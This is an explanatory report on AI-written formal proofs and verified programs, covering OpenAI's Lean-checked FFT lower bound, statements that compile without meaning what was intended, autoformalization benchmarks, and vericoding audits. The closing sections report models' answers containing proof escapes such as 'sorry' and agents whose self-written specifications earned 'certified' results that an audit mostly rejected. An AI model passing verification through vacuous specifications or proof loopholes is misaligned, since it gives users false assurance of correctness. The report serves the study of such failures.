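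In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the collection, only some of the results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

On November 24, OpenAI published a result, with a machine-checked Lean proof, on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard algorithm takes about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

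Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on a single computer, which took about four hours. The proof contained no unfinished steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The check also rejected a statement deliberately altered to have an exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Readers can therefore trust the theorem without following the proof, but they still have to read the statement, because the kernel cannot check whether the formal definitions of an operation and of the Fourier transform match the usual ones. These definitions are short, and Maier found that they match the paper. The Lean proof leaves out a further result on multiplying polynomials. The theorem is also only about the number of operations, so it does not show that a real computer would run faster.

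### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A statement in Lean can pass the type checker without expressing what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, and all three pass. The first is correct. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third states that for every point y in the set there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The third error is probably the most dangerous, because a model can prove the statement and the kernel will accept the proof.

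*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and two of these models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each translation was faithful. GPT-5.2 helped judge its own translations, which make up the first three rows of the table. On a separate sample of 59 statements, this judging method agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases.

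| System | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

With compiler feedback, many more translations were faithful, but the number that compiled without being judged faithful also rose, from 9 to 76. One statement was about a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translation also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the claim is false.

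For GPT-5.2 with all its tools, human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. The last two rows of the table probably understate the newer models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 was the only judge of their translations, and when GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its 54 rejections more closely, they found real errors in 4. The true rate of faithful translations may therefore be around 94%, but Claude Opus 5.5's review included its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen the statements in training, because the textbooks are public.

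Graduate-level mathematics is harder, partly because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions it needs. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on statements from 103 textbooks. In 9.8% of cases, the best system produced a statement that compiled and was judged faithful. For Kimina, a specialized model, 27.3% of statements compiled, but only 2.3% both compiled and were judged faithful. These models are much weaker than the current leaders, and in a separate test the judge was right on only 75% of the statements.

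### Programs with proofs

The same method can verify software. The model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on thousands of such tasks, mostly allowing five attempts per task, with error messages between attempts. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, which may partly explain Lean's lower rate, but the sets of tasks also differed. Models were improving quickly at the time. On the related task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

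The software also had to search each answer for ways around the proof, such as `sorry`, the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues found loopholes in the tasks themselves, too. A trivial program could satisfy a handful of the specifications, because those specifications left out part of the original description.

More can go wrong if the model also writes the specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs in Lean, the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.6 obtained certified results for 148 of 161 tasks, but the audit accepted only 56 of them. For 13 tasks with a sound reference specification, none of the tested agents wrote a specification that matched it.

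Translating already verified software avoids much of this problem, because the theorems to prove are already written in the original. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel translated CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks.
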